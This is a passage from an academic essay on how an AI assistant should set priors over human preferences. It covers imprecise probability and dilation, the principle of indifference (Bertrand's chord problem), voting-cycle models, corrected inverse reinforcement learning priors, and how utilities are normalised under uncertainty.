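For example, suppose an assistant is certain that the probability of Alice welcoming a booking is 0.6. The booking is worth 10 if she welcomes it and −10 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 2. Alice is about to nod or shake her head, but in some places a nod means no. The assistant's priors for a nod meaning yes range from 0.1 to 0.9, and it treats the nod's meaning as independent of what she wants. Whether she nods or shakes her head, updating by Bayes' rule changes the assistant's probability that she welcomes the booking from exactly 0.6 to a range from 0.14 to 0.93.

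In the worst case, booking is now worth about −7, so an assistant following the worst-case rule will do nothing. It can foresee this before she moves, so it would rather book without looking. Philosophers call the widening "dilation". Pedersen and Wheeler (2014), in *Demystifying Dilation*, report that critics see it as a defect of imprecise probability, while others blame Bayesian updating.

The assistant could avoid the problem by committing to a plan in advance. "Book whatever she does" is worth 2 under every prior, and no other plan has a better worst case, so looking does no harm if the assistant sticks to it. However, the assistant would then have to book after seeing the gesture, even though reapplying the worst-case rule at that point would favor not booking. The problem also depends on the signal being ambiguous. If Alice's answer is reliable and free, the original off-switch theorem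 applies to every prior in the set, so the assistant has no reason to avoid asking.

A simpler response would be not to build machines that care about ambiguity. Neth thinks this would be a significant sacrifice, because many people care about ambiguity and may want their machines to do the same. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue can justify both choices.

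### Where the set ends

The most common complaint about sets of priors is that someone still has to choose their boundaries. The hotel example shows how much that choice can matter. Asking still costs 12, and the designer considers adding an optimistic prior, uniform from −10 to 90, or a pessimistic one, uniform from −90 to 10. The table shows the largest regret for each option.

| Priors in the set | Book | Ask | Do nothing | Minimax regret selects |
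|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 10 | 4 | 10 | asking |
| With the optimistic prior | 10 | 11.5 | 40 | booking |
| With the pessimistic prior | 40 | 11.5 | 10 | doing nothing |
| With both | 40 | 11.5 | 40 | asking |

A designer can't simply include every prior, because the machine would then never learn. If its initial probabilities that a traveller is thrifty range from 0.1 to 0.9, five cheap choices in a row raise the lowest to about 0.98. If the set contains every probability between 0 and 1, it will still contain all of them however many choices the machine observes.

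Methods that use no prior need bounds too. Suppose the assistant assumes only that the booking is worth between −B and B to Alice. Asking leaves her 12 worse off than the best choice would have, whatever she wants, while booking or doing nothing could leave her B worse off. Under minimax regret, the assistant therefore asks only if B is more than 12. If there is no bound, it asks no matter how much worse off asking leaves her. Worst-case reward learning has the same difficulty, since an unbounded reward function can make almost any action look disastrous. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get their bounds by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the list of possible preferences is finite.

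Defenders of sets accept that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, but think a set misrepresents limited evidence less than a single distribution does. A set can also reduce what the designer has to judge. If the optimistic prior shifts along the scale while keeping its width of 100, minimax regret switches from asking to booking when that prior gives Alice less than a 20% chance of refusing. The designer then only has to decide whether that much confidence is credible, which is easier than choosing one distribution for everything Alice might want.

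## Does an even spread of probability depend on how preferences are described?

Neth's assistant spreads probability evenly over what a hotel booking is worth to Alice, and Ramachandran and Amir's machine spreads it evenly over the reward of each state. In each case someone had to choose the quantity. A distribution that is even over one quantity is usually uneven over another, so the principle of indifference can give several answers to one question. The best-known examples of this problem, and the most careful attempts to solve it, concern geometry.

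### Chords and cubes

In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. There are at least three ways to apply the principle:

- Spread probability evenly over the distance from the circle's centre to the chord's midpoint. The chord is long enough if this distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
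- Fix one end of the chord and spread probability evenly over its direction. The long chords take up the middle third of the angles, so the answer is 1/3.
- Spread probability evenly over the area in which the midpoint can lie. The long chords have midpoints in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), has the same structure but needs less geometry. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* gives a version in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about them. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2 if one spreads probability evenly over side length, 1/4 if one spreads it evenly over face area, and 1/8 if one spreads it evenly over volume.

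Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that Bertrand's question has a single answer. The question doesn't mention which way the observer is facing, how big the circle is or where it lies. If it has an answer at all, Jaynes reasoned, the answer can't depend on any of these. Turning the observer round shows that only the midpoint's distance from the centre matters. Changing the size of the circle then leaves a family of distributions with one free number, q, under which the chord is long enough with probability

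(1/2)^q.

This already excludes Bertrand's answer of 1/3, because the distribution that gives it isn't in the family. Finally, Jaynes considers a straw that falls across two overlapping circles, one slightly to the side of the other. The problem is the same for both circles, so the distribution must be the same too. This is true only if q is 1, which makes the answer 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution very closely.

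Jaynes concluded from this that people should be indifferent between problems rather than events, which means giving the same answer to any two problems that the wording doesn't distinguish. He argued that people make mistakes when they are indifferent between events, because their intuitions about which events are equally possible conflict.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that the choice of straws had already determined the answer. When Jaynes moves the circle, the straw stays where it is and the chord's midpoint changes. Suppose instead that each straw pivots on a dart, and the point where the dart lands becomes the chord's midpoint. If the circle moves, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes. The same requirement, that position shouldn't matter, then gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. Drory also derives 1/3 from the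 same three symmetries, for a chord that starts at a random point on the edge and runs in a random direction. Drory tested this by repeatedly standing a thin stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (0.339) were longer than the triangle's side.

Drory argues that symmetry works well once the method of producing the chord is specified, but that it doesn't determine which method to use. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further, proving that every answer from 0 to 1 is possible if indifference requires only that rotating the circle leaves the probabilities unchanged.

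Jaynes acknowledged that the method doesn't solve every such problem. He left open, for example, the problem of a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. Spreading probability evenly over the share of wine gives a probability of 1/2 that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine, while spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries at once.

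### The same problem with preferences

The wine-and-water problem also arises with preferences. Suppose an assistant knows only that a traveller would pay somewhere between £10 and £40 to save an hour. One flight is an hour shorter than another and costs £25 more. If the assistant spreads probability evenly over pounds per hour, the traveller wants the shorter flight with probability 0.5. If it spreads probability evenly over minutes per pound, which run from 1.5 to 6, the probability is 0.2. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of either quantity treats the two descriptions alike and gives 0.34. But many other distributions also treat them alike, so this requirement doesn't determine the answer.

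A case that is harder to dismiss starts with three outcomes, whose utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the prior treats all the outcomes alike. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we can rescale the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. The only number left is m, the rescaled utility of the middle outcome. In the earlier holiday example, Bangkok has an m of 3/4 because the person finds it just as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff.

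Rescaling also removes the mean and the spread of the distribution the utilities came from, so neither affects m. Its shape does.

| Distribution of each utility | Probability that m is above 0.5 | Probability that m is above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Exponential | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Mirrored exponential | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When the draws are uniform and the lowest and highest are known, the remaining one is equally likely to be anywhere between them. So m is uniform and exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.20.

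For exponential draws, let D₁ be the gap between the worst and middle outcomes, and D₂ the gap between the middle and best. An exponential distribution has no memory: given that a draw exceeds some value, the excess has the same exponential distribution as before. D₁ is therefore the smaller of two exponential quantities, which makes it exponential with rate 2, while D₂ is exponential with rate 1 and independent of D₁. Since m is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), it exceeds 0.8 when D₁ is more than four times D₂. The probability of this is

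∫ exp(−y)·exp(−8y) dy = 1/9,

where y runs over the possible values of D₂. Mirroring the distribution swaps the two gaps, and the probability becomes

∫ 2·exp(−2x)·exp(−4x) dx = 1/3.

In the Gaussian case, the three utilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. A cloud of independent Gaussian draws looks round when viewed along the line where all three utilities are equal, so every direction around that line is equally likely. Each ranking of the outcomes takes up a 60-degree wedge, and the angle θ from the middle of the wedge satisfies tan θ = (2m − 1)/√3. When m is 0.8, θ is 19.1 degrees, which leaves 10.9 of the 60 degrees beyond it, so the probability that m exceeds 0.8 is about 0.18.

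With exponential utilities, most outcomes are about equally poor and a few are far better, so a person usually prefers a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes to the middle one. With mirrored exponential utilities, most outcomes are fine and a few are terrible, so the person usually prefers the middle outcome to the coin toss. An assistant predicting this choice will therefore guess differently under the two priors, although both treat the three outcomes alike.

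Requiring symmetry between liking and disliking, as Whelan does for comparisons, excludes these two distributions. If every preference reverses, m becomes 1 − m, so the distribution of m must be symmetric around one half. The uniform and Gaussian distributions both meet this requirement, and the difference between 0.20 and 0.18 will seldom change a decision.

But other symmetric distributions differ from these by much more. Suppose each utility is equally likely to be very close to −1 or very close to 1. Three times in eight, two outcomes are near the top and one is near the bottom, so m is almost 1. The probability that m exceeds 0.8 is therefore at least 0.375. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a two-peaked distribution for tasks with a few valuable goals, so this example isn't contrived.

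### Rankings in a group

Majority preferences can form a cycle, which is a problem for an assistant that serves several people by following the majority. In an example from *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. How often an assistant should expect such a cycle depends on which possibilities it treats as equally probable.

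Three candidates can be ranked in six ways. Under the model social-choice theorists call impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, independently of the other voters. Three voters therefore have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. The three rankings in the example produce a cycle regardless of which voter holds each one, so they account for six combinations. The reversed rankings account for another six. The probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

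Impartial anonymous culture gives equal probability to every anonymous profile, which records how many voters hold each ranking but not who they are. There are 56 such profiles for three voters, and two of them produce cycles, so the probability of a cycle is 2/56, or 3.6%. For a very large electorate, the probability is 8.8% under impartial culture and 6.25% under impartial anonymous culture.

The models differ because three different rankings can be assigned to three voters in six ways, while a ranking shared by all three can be assigned in only one. The anonymous model counts each combination of rankings once, however many ways it can be assigned, which makes agreement more probable. All three voters submit the same ranking with probability 6/56 under the anonymous model and 6/216 under the model that distinguishes between voters.

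This also affects what an assistant can learn. Suppose it has seen two people submit the ranking A, B, C. The probability that a third person submits the same ranking is still 1/6 under impartial culture, but rises to 3/8 under the anonymous model. An assistant that begins with an even spread over every combination of individual rankings can never learn anything about one person's ranking from another's, which no designer with data about people would want.

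Real electorates have far fewer cycles than either model predicts. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every rival head to head, and an election with a cycle at the top has none. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) examines elections that fill several seats, where the equivalent is a group of winners who each beat every candidate outside the group. Only 18 of 1,079 Scottish elections had no such group.

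Outside politics, the results vary much more. Of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, 73.62% had a Condorcet winner, according to *BallotRank*. These polls are small and offer many options, so ties and cycles are more likely. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers data ranging from cycling races to city rankings. It finds a strict Condorcet winner in 86% of all its elections but in only 37% of the city rankings. Another 28% of the city rankings have a candidate that no rival beats.

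A more realistic description doesn't always give a better prior either. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) compares models with 416 real elections for a different anomaly, in which a candidate wins in two separate groups of voters but loses when the groups combine. Although many real voters rank only some of the candidates, the anonymous model that assumes complete rankings generally matched the data better than the one that allows partial rankings.

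### Even over rewards, uneven over behaviour

For tasks with many steps, a designer can spread probability over reward functions or over the behaviour they lead to. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the two conflict and propose a correction. In their setting, a machine watches a person in one environment and then acts on that person's behalf in another, where actions may have different effects or some states may be off limits. Many reward functions fit what the person did but lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

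Lazzati and Metelli consider three ways for a machine to plan when many reward functions fit the evidence. It can pick any one of them, which they call too optimistic. It can plan for the worst one, which they consider too conservative and hard to compute. Or it can average over all of them, which requires a prior. The usual prior is Ramachandran and Amir's uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1.

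Their counterexample has two states with two actions each. The states are like a village with one job and a town with two jobs, and a person in the village can either stay or move permanently to the town. A policy specifies whether the person stays and which job they would take in town. The person is very patient, so only the rewards of the jobs matter, not the reward of the journey.

| Policy | When it is best | Probability under the uniform prior |
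|---|---|---|
| Stay, but take the first town job if in town | village job best, first town job next | 1/6 |
| Stay, but take the second town job if in town | village job best, second town job next | 1/6 |
| Move and take the first town job | first town job best | 1/3 |
| Move and take the second town job | second town job best | 1/3 |

Lazzati and Metelli calculate the first row, and the same reasoning gives the others. Before the machine sees the person act, it gives moving a probability of 2/3, because the town has two chances to beat the village. Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias because they think a prior that contains no information should give each of the four policies a probability of 1/4.

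They find a similar effect for noisily rational people. With one state, two actions and β = 1, the uniform prior gives a weight of 2 to someone who picks each action half the time. Someone who picks them with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 gets a weight of 2 − ln 2, about 1.31. The prior therefore favours people who seem to care little which action they take.

### The corrected priors

The correction starts from another way of writing a reward function. Let V(s) be the most that the person can earn from state s onwards. Let L(s, a) be the loss from taking action a there once and then acting optimally, which is zero for the best action. Then

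R(s, a) = V(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) − L(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, T gives their probabilities and γ is the discount factor. For any deterministic policy, choosing the values V and the losses L freely produces exactly the reward functions that make that policy optimal.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore put limits on V and L instead of on the rewards. Each loss lies between 0 and a constant C₂, and each value lies between −C₁·k and C₁·k, where k depends on the policy. With S states and N actions, the volume of reward functions that make a policy optimal is

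|det W|·(2·C₁·k)^S·C₂^(S(N−1)).

The matrix W describes how the policy moves the person between states, and its determinant measures how much the change of variables stretches or shrinks the volume. Some policies were more probable than others only because their determinants differed. Setting k to |det W|^(−1/S) cancels the determinant, so every deterministic policy gets the same volume. In the village example, each of the four policies now has a probability of 1/4.

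The cancellation evens out the probabilities of policies, but it also makes the strength of people's preferences uneven. If γ is 0.9, k is 10 for the two policies that stay and about 3.2 for the two that move. The corrected prior makes staying more probable by allowing the total value of a life in the village to reach greater extremes, good or bad, than that of a life that begins there and moves to town.

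Lazzati and Metelli define similar priors for two models of noisily rational humans. They call the priors a mathematical tool for giving all relevant policies equal weight, and don't claim that people's rewards follow any of these distributions.

For an optimal person, the values V average to zero across the reward functions that fit the observations, because their limits are symmetric. The average loss is C₂/2 for each rejected action and zero for the chosen one. After rescaling, the average reward function gives 1 for doing what the person did in a state they visited, 0 for doing anything else there, and 1/N for every action in a state they didn't visit. For one of the noisily rational models, the average reward of an action is the logarithm of the person's probability of taking it.

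The first of these functions closely resembles one of Mindermann and Armstrong's degenerate accounts, in which the missed-flight traveller wants to do exactly what they do. Here the function is an average, not a hypothesis to which the machine has come to assign high probability. But a machine that plans with this function will still copy everything the traveller does, including the mistakes, because it assumes the traveller acts optimally.

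### What the simulations show

Lazzati and Metelli ran their method on a 10-by-10 grid, where a simulated expert could move in four directions or stay put. In one test the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment every direction was reversed, so "left" moved right. In some runs certain cells were also off limits.

The method's policy tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert took them. If it started elsewhere, it first went to one of those cells. It behaved much like a policy designed to match how often the expert took each action in each cell. The main difference was that the matching policy concentrated on the cells where the expert spent the most time, while the new method's policy treated all visited cells equally. When an obstacle was in the way and the discount factor was 0.9, the matching policy went around it, and the new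 method's policy went to nearer cells instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new method's policy also went around the obstacle.

Both did better than two cruder approaches. The first, copying the expert's policy and acting at random in unfamiliar cells, produced what Lazzati and Metelli describe as quite meaningless behaviour. The second, planning with an arbitrary reward function that fitted the demonstrations, produced behaviour that had little to do with the expert's.

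These simulations are small illustrations in which the machine knew the expert's policy exactly wherever the expert went. They show that averaging gives more sensible behaviour than picking a reward function at random, but not that the corrected prior serves people better than the uniform one, because they neither compare the two priors nor score the results against the expert's actual reward function.

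### A prior that changes with the room

The corrected prior depends on the environment through W, and it has a different form for each human model. If the person walks into another building, or if the designer decides that the person is noisily rational rather than optimal, the machine's prior over what the person wants has to change, even though the person's preferences haven't. Jeffreys's rule similarly depends on the question the machine plans to ask.

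This is a problem for Lazzati and Metelli's task, because the machine learns in one environment and acts in another. They prove that a prior corrected for the first environment can be biased in the second. In their example, a patient person in the first environment can't leave one place and has two actions available there, each with probability 1/2 of being best. In the second environment, the second action instead moves the person permanently to another place. If C₁ and C₂ are both 1, their formulas give staying a probability of about 0.40 of being best and leaving about 0.60.

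They also report a result in favour of the ordinary uniform prior. If the machine doesn't know what the actions do and treats all possible effects as equally probable, the uniform prior over rewards gives every deterministic policy of an optimal person the same weight on average. This is because exchanging the effects of two actions produces another environment that was equally probable to begin with. So for an optimal person, the bias appears only once the machine knows its environment. The result doesn't hold for noisily rational people.

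That makes it doubtful that "bias" is the right word. The uniform prior treats the three jobs alike, so each is best with probability 1/3. The corrected prior treats the four policies alike, so the village job is best with probability 1/2 and each town job with probability 1/4. Someone who knows only that two of the jobs are in town seems to have good reason to expect a move.

Each prior also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the designer records three roads to town as three separate actions, the probability of moving rises from 1/2 to 3/4 under an even spread over policies but stays at 2/3 under the uniform prior over rewards. If the designer instead lists one of the town jobs twice, with an independent reward for each entry, the probability rises from 2/3 to 3/4 under the uniform prior over rewards but stays at 1/2 under the even spread over policies.

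### Is any description privileged?

Some descriptions are clearly worse than others. A prior shouldn't depend on the names of the options, or on the zero point and unit of a utility function, because these contain no information about the person. This is a good reason to describe preferences over the three holidays by m, which corresponds to a choice the person could make. But it doesn't follow that the prior over m should be uniform, just as being able to describe a cube by its length doesn't mean that the prior over length should be uniform.

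A follower of Keynes could look for the finest description, since Keynes applied indifference only to possibilities that can't be split further. Each of the three holidays is a gamble over many smaller outcomes, such as the weather, the food and the people one meets. If the utilities of these smaller outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, a holiday's utility is an average of many draws, which is close to Gaussian whether the draws were uniform or exponential. As the description gets finer, the other three rows of the table therefore move towards the Gaussian row, in which m is above 0.8 with probability 0.18.

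This is the best case for a privileged description, but it assumes that a person's utilities for the smaller outcomes are independent. Someone who hates hot weather will dislike it in every hot country, so those utilities vary together. Independence also stops a machine from using the preferences it has observed to predict others, as it does under impartial culture. The even spread over policies has the same defect, because it makes what a person does in one state independent of what they would do in any other. That is why the average reward function treats every action alike in states the person hasn't visited. To predict unobserved preferences from observed ones, a machine needs a prior that makes some combinations of preferences more probable than others, so a description under which they are all equally probable is the wrong one.

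Schwarz asks in what respect possibilities must be similar to deserve equal probability, and appeals to simplicity for an answer. Simplicity would favour some descriptions over others, but how simple a description is depends on the language in which one measures it.

Drory's analysis of the chords suggests a better way to choose. Once the procedure was clear, symmetry gave the right answer, which was different for straws and sticks. For preferences, the equivalent of the procedure would be an account of how people come to have them, including which preferences people share and which tend to occur together. A designer could use such an account to judge whether a few outcomes matter far more than the rest, and so whether an exponential or a Gaussian shape is closer to the truth. But the account would consist of facts about people, and someone would still have to decide which people resemble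 the one the machine will serve.

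## Can probabilities over preferences be separated from units of utility?

Suppose a designer has chosen a description of preferences and a prior that everyone accepts. Under that prior, a person values only outcome X with probability 0.6 and only outcome Y with probability 0.4. Each hypothesis has a utility function that gives 1 to the outcome the person values and 0 to the other. X then has an expected utility of 0.6 and Y has 0.4, so the assistant provides X. If the designer doubles the second utility function, Y is worth 2 under that hypothesis. Preferences don't determine the unit of utility, so both hypotheses still describe the same preferences, with the same probabilities. But Y now has an expected utility of 0.8, so the assistant provides Y instead.

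### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that a designer who sets both probabilities and units is really choosing one number for each hypothesis. Their derivation has three steps:

- For each hypothesis m, take the gap between the highest and lowest values of its utility function. Call this gap the scale, k(m).
- Subtract the lowest value and divide by the scale, so that every utility function runs from 0 to 1. (A function that gives everything the same value becomes 0 throughout.)
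- Multiply each probability by the scale, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one.

Write u(s) for the expected utility of a strategy s under hypothesis m, and n(s) for the same quantity after rescaling. Then

Σ P(m)·u(s) = Σ P(m)·k(m)·n(s) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every strategy, so it can't affect the choice. The weight that remains is the hypothesis's loudness:

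L(m) = P(m)·k(m) / Σ P(m′)·k(m′).

Maximising expected utility with the original probabilities and units always gives the same decision as maximising the loudness-weighted average of the rescaled utility functions. In the opening example, doubling the second unit changes the loudness of the two hypotheses from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.43 and 0.57.

Loudness also affects whether the assistant asks. Suppose asking reveals which outcome the person values but uses up a fraction c of the utility range under either hypothesis. Asking is then worth 1 − c, and guessing is worth the larger of the two loudnesses.

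| Unit of the second utility function | Loudness of "values X" | Loudness of "values Y" | Choice without asking | Asks if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | X | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | Y | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.87 | Y | 0.13 |

In the last row, the assistant still considers X more probable, but it is as reluctant to ask as it would be if it were 87% sure that the person values Y.

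Symmetry, simplicity or a survey might justify the prior of 0.6, but the factor k(m) would still be undetermined. Fallenstein and Stiennon consider the reply that people could set the scales using their intuitions about how strong different preferences are. They doubt that such intuitions are always available, and think the problem is worse for a machine that is learning what someone else wants. The machine uses utility functions only because they represent the other person's choices, and nothing in those choices makes the preferences under one hypothesis "twice as strong" as under another.

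The same ambiguity affects Savage's definition of probability as betting odds. Suppose someone will pay at most £10 for a ticket worth £100 if they fall ill. They might think illness has a 10% probability, or they might put it at about 5% and expect money to be worth twice as much to them when they are ill. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's theory derives a unique prior from a person's choices only by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the circumstances. No choice can test that assumption, and without it infinitely many priors fit the same choices. An auditor who saw only an assistant's decisions would have the same difficulty working out its prior.

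We can separate probability from scale by looking at an assistant's predictions, but not by looking at its decisions. If people who value X ask for X, an assistant with the prior above should expect 60% of people to ask for X, whatever units the designer used. Loudness can't be used as a forecast in this way. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that its values depend on how the utility functions were rescaled, so they don't by themselves measure how likely a hypothesis is. A designer can therefore check the probabilities against data, but needs some other way to set the scales.

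### Equal ranges and equal variances

Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) reviews the proposed solutions. Ted Lockhart proposes treating the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad, which he defends as fair to the competing theories. This would restore X in the opening example, since utilities under both hypotheses would again run from 0 to 1.

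The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that the choice of the two extremes is arbitrary. It can also lead to very bad results. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that sorts nearly all actions into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, one lie is as bad under the second as 10 billion lives of agony are under the first. Under this method, Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory were only one in 100 million.

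An assistant could make the opposite mistake and ignore a real danger. In the earlier case, 2% of guests have a nut allergy. Suppose the rest slightly prefer the dish with nuts. If there are only two dishes, giving both kinds of guest the same utility range turns the slight preference and the dangerous reaction into the same gap of 1. The dish with nuts scores 0.98 against 0.02, so the assistant serves it.

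MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the options' scores from their mean. Their two arguments both rely on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point. Theories that score every option the same never influence a decision, and they all lie along a line. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so giving theories equal variance puts them all at the same distance. The second argument comes from voting. Starting from complete uncertainty about how confidence will be divided among the theories, a small increase in confidence in any theory should improve the decision by the same expected amount, as measured by that theory. Only equal variance achieves this if the same scales are used to make the decision and measure the improvement.

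Equalising variances helps Sophie. A theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so equalising variances shrinks that range. It doesn't help the guest with the allergy, because with two equally weighted options it gives the same result as equalising ranges.

The variance also depends on how one counts the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example where one theory scores four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If someone splits the last option into two versions that differ in no important way, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory has to be scaled down relative to the first. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. This works, but someone has to choose the sizes, which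 form a measure over the options much like the base measure that maximum entropy needs.

### Why the set of options matters

An option that nobody would choose can change the result under equal ranges. Suppose the assistant from the opening example, with both units set to 1, discovers a third option, Z. People who value X dislike Z even more than they dislike Y, and people who value Y are indifferent between Z and X.

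| Option | Utility if the person values X | Utility if the person values Y | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Z | −1 | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding Z widens the range of the first utility function to 2. After rescaling, Y has a utility of 0.5 under that function, so Y scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 overall and beats X. Rescaling to equal variance also reverses the choice. A company that controlled the menu could therefore steer the assistant by adding options the company never expected anyone to take.

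A designer can avoid the problem by normalising over every conceivable outcome instead of the options at hand. This would also protect the guest with the allergy, because if both utility functions ran from death to the best possible life, the pleasure of nuts would take up a tiny part of the range and a fatal reaction would take up most of it. But the designer would have to know where every option stands among all conceivable ones, and some utility functions have no highest or lowest value. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over the available options because people can at least estimate the result, even though removing an unchosen option may then change the choice.

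They also recommend equal variance only as a fallback, for theories whose strengths can't be compared. One of their objections to using it more widely involves two theories that agree about the value of human lives, only one of which also values animals. The first theory might assign a value of 100 both to a world of 100 people and to a world that also contains 800 animals, while the second might value them at 100 and 500. Giving both theories equal ranges shrinks the second theory's figures to 20 and 100, as if valuing animals meant caring less about people. An assistant that equalized ranges would make the same error about a user who might have one more interest than it had assumed.

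### A common yardstick

Another remedy is to find something that matters equally under every hypothesis and measure everything else against it. For an assistant, money and time are obvious candidates. Suppose a direct flight saves an hour and costs £20 more than a flight with a stop. With probability 0.6, the traveller is thrifty and values an hour at £10. Otherwise, the traveller is hurried and values it at £40.

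| Yardstick | Direct flight, if thrifty | Direct flight, if hurried | Average | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | −£10 | +£20 | +£2 | direct |
| Time | −1 hour | +0.5 hours | −0.4 hours | with a stop |

The money row is right only if a pound matters as much to the hurried traveller as to the thrifty one, and the time row only if an hour does. Which is right depends on why the hurried traveller would pay more to save time. If it is because they are richer, a pound matters less to them and time is the better unit. If it is because they are busier, money is better. The designer may have evidence about this, such as the traveller's income, but it has to come from outside the choice between flights.

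Two hypotheses can also be scaled to agree about one case and still disagree about another. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian, who counts every year of life equally, with a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less. In their example, the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its total years. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, they are worth 9 and about 0.54. If the two are assumed to agree about the 16-year-old, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are assumed to agree about the 64-year-old, it equals about 17. The exchange rate varies in the same way with money if the hypotheses disagree about how quickly extra money loses its value.

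### Real comparisons of strength

MacAskill and colleagues think that strengths are often comparable in their own right. In their example, Sophie used to value her family's welfare above strangers' and now values everyone's equally. She might have decided that family ties add no value, or that everyone deserves the concern she used to reserve for her family. Both views rank all options and gambles identically, but much more is at stake on the second. MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference by treating moral value as a real quantity, like mass. It makes sense to suppose that every object has twice the mass we thought, even though the ratios between their masses would be the same.

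If the strength of a person's desires is also a real quantity, doubling a utility function describes someone who wants everything twice as much, and the prior can range over strengths as well as rankings. If utility is only a summary of choices, as Fallenstein and Stiennon assume, there are no strengths for the prior to cover. The nut allergy example supports the view that comparisons of strength between people are real, since hardly anyone doubts that a dangerous reaction matters more to one guest than a slightly duller dinner does to another. But it is much harder to compare how strongly a thrifty traveller and a hurried one feel about £20.

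Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests using the strength of one person's desires as the common scale. In one example, a lottery winner is choosing between giving to a malaria charity and giving to family. A moral theory with probability 0.4 scores these at 1,000 and 10, and one with probability 0.6 scores them at 40 and 60. The charity has the higher expected score, 424 to 40. Dividing the first theory's scores by 100 would leave the theory unchanged, but family would then win by about 36 to 28. Makins would ask the winner how much they would want each option, supposing each theory were true. The answers all measure one person's desires, so they share a unit.

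The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that such comparisons are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and we can't compare evaluations from different standpoints. Makins replies that people do this all the time, for example when they find the beach more desirable if it is sunny than if it rains. We also compare probabilities across suppositions without difficulty.

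An assistant that used this method would need to know whose desires to consult. A designer or host can say how much worse an allergic reaction would be than a dull dinner, and known frequencies help put a number on the difference. A host who leaves out nuts because 2% of guests are allergic must think a reaction is at least 49 times as bad as missing the nuts, since 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49. But this measures how much the host cares about each guest, which may differ from how much the guests care. The user's own desires are a better guide if the user can imagine having the preferences in question.

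A designer who can't find the right scale and averages over several still has to choose a fixed unit, and that choice can change which option ranks higher. Suppose one unit under the second hypothesis is equally likely to be worth 10 units or 0.1 units under the first. The average conversion factor is then 5.05 in either direction. In the first hypothesis's units, Y is worth 0.4 × 5.05 = 2.02 and X is worth 0.6, so Y ranks higher. In the second's units, X is worth 0.6 × 5.05 = 3.03 and Y is worth 0.4, so X ranks higher.

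### Noise as a unit

Reward learning seems to offer a way out, because the noisily rational model links the size of a utility difference to how often people make mistakes. For tasks with many steps, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the model as

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, a)),

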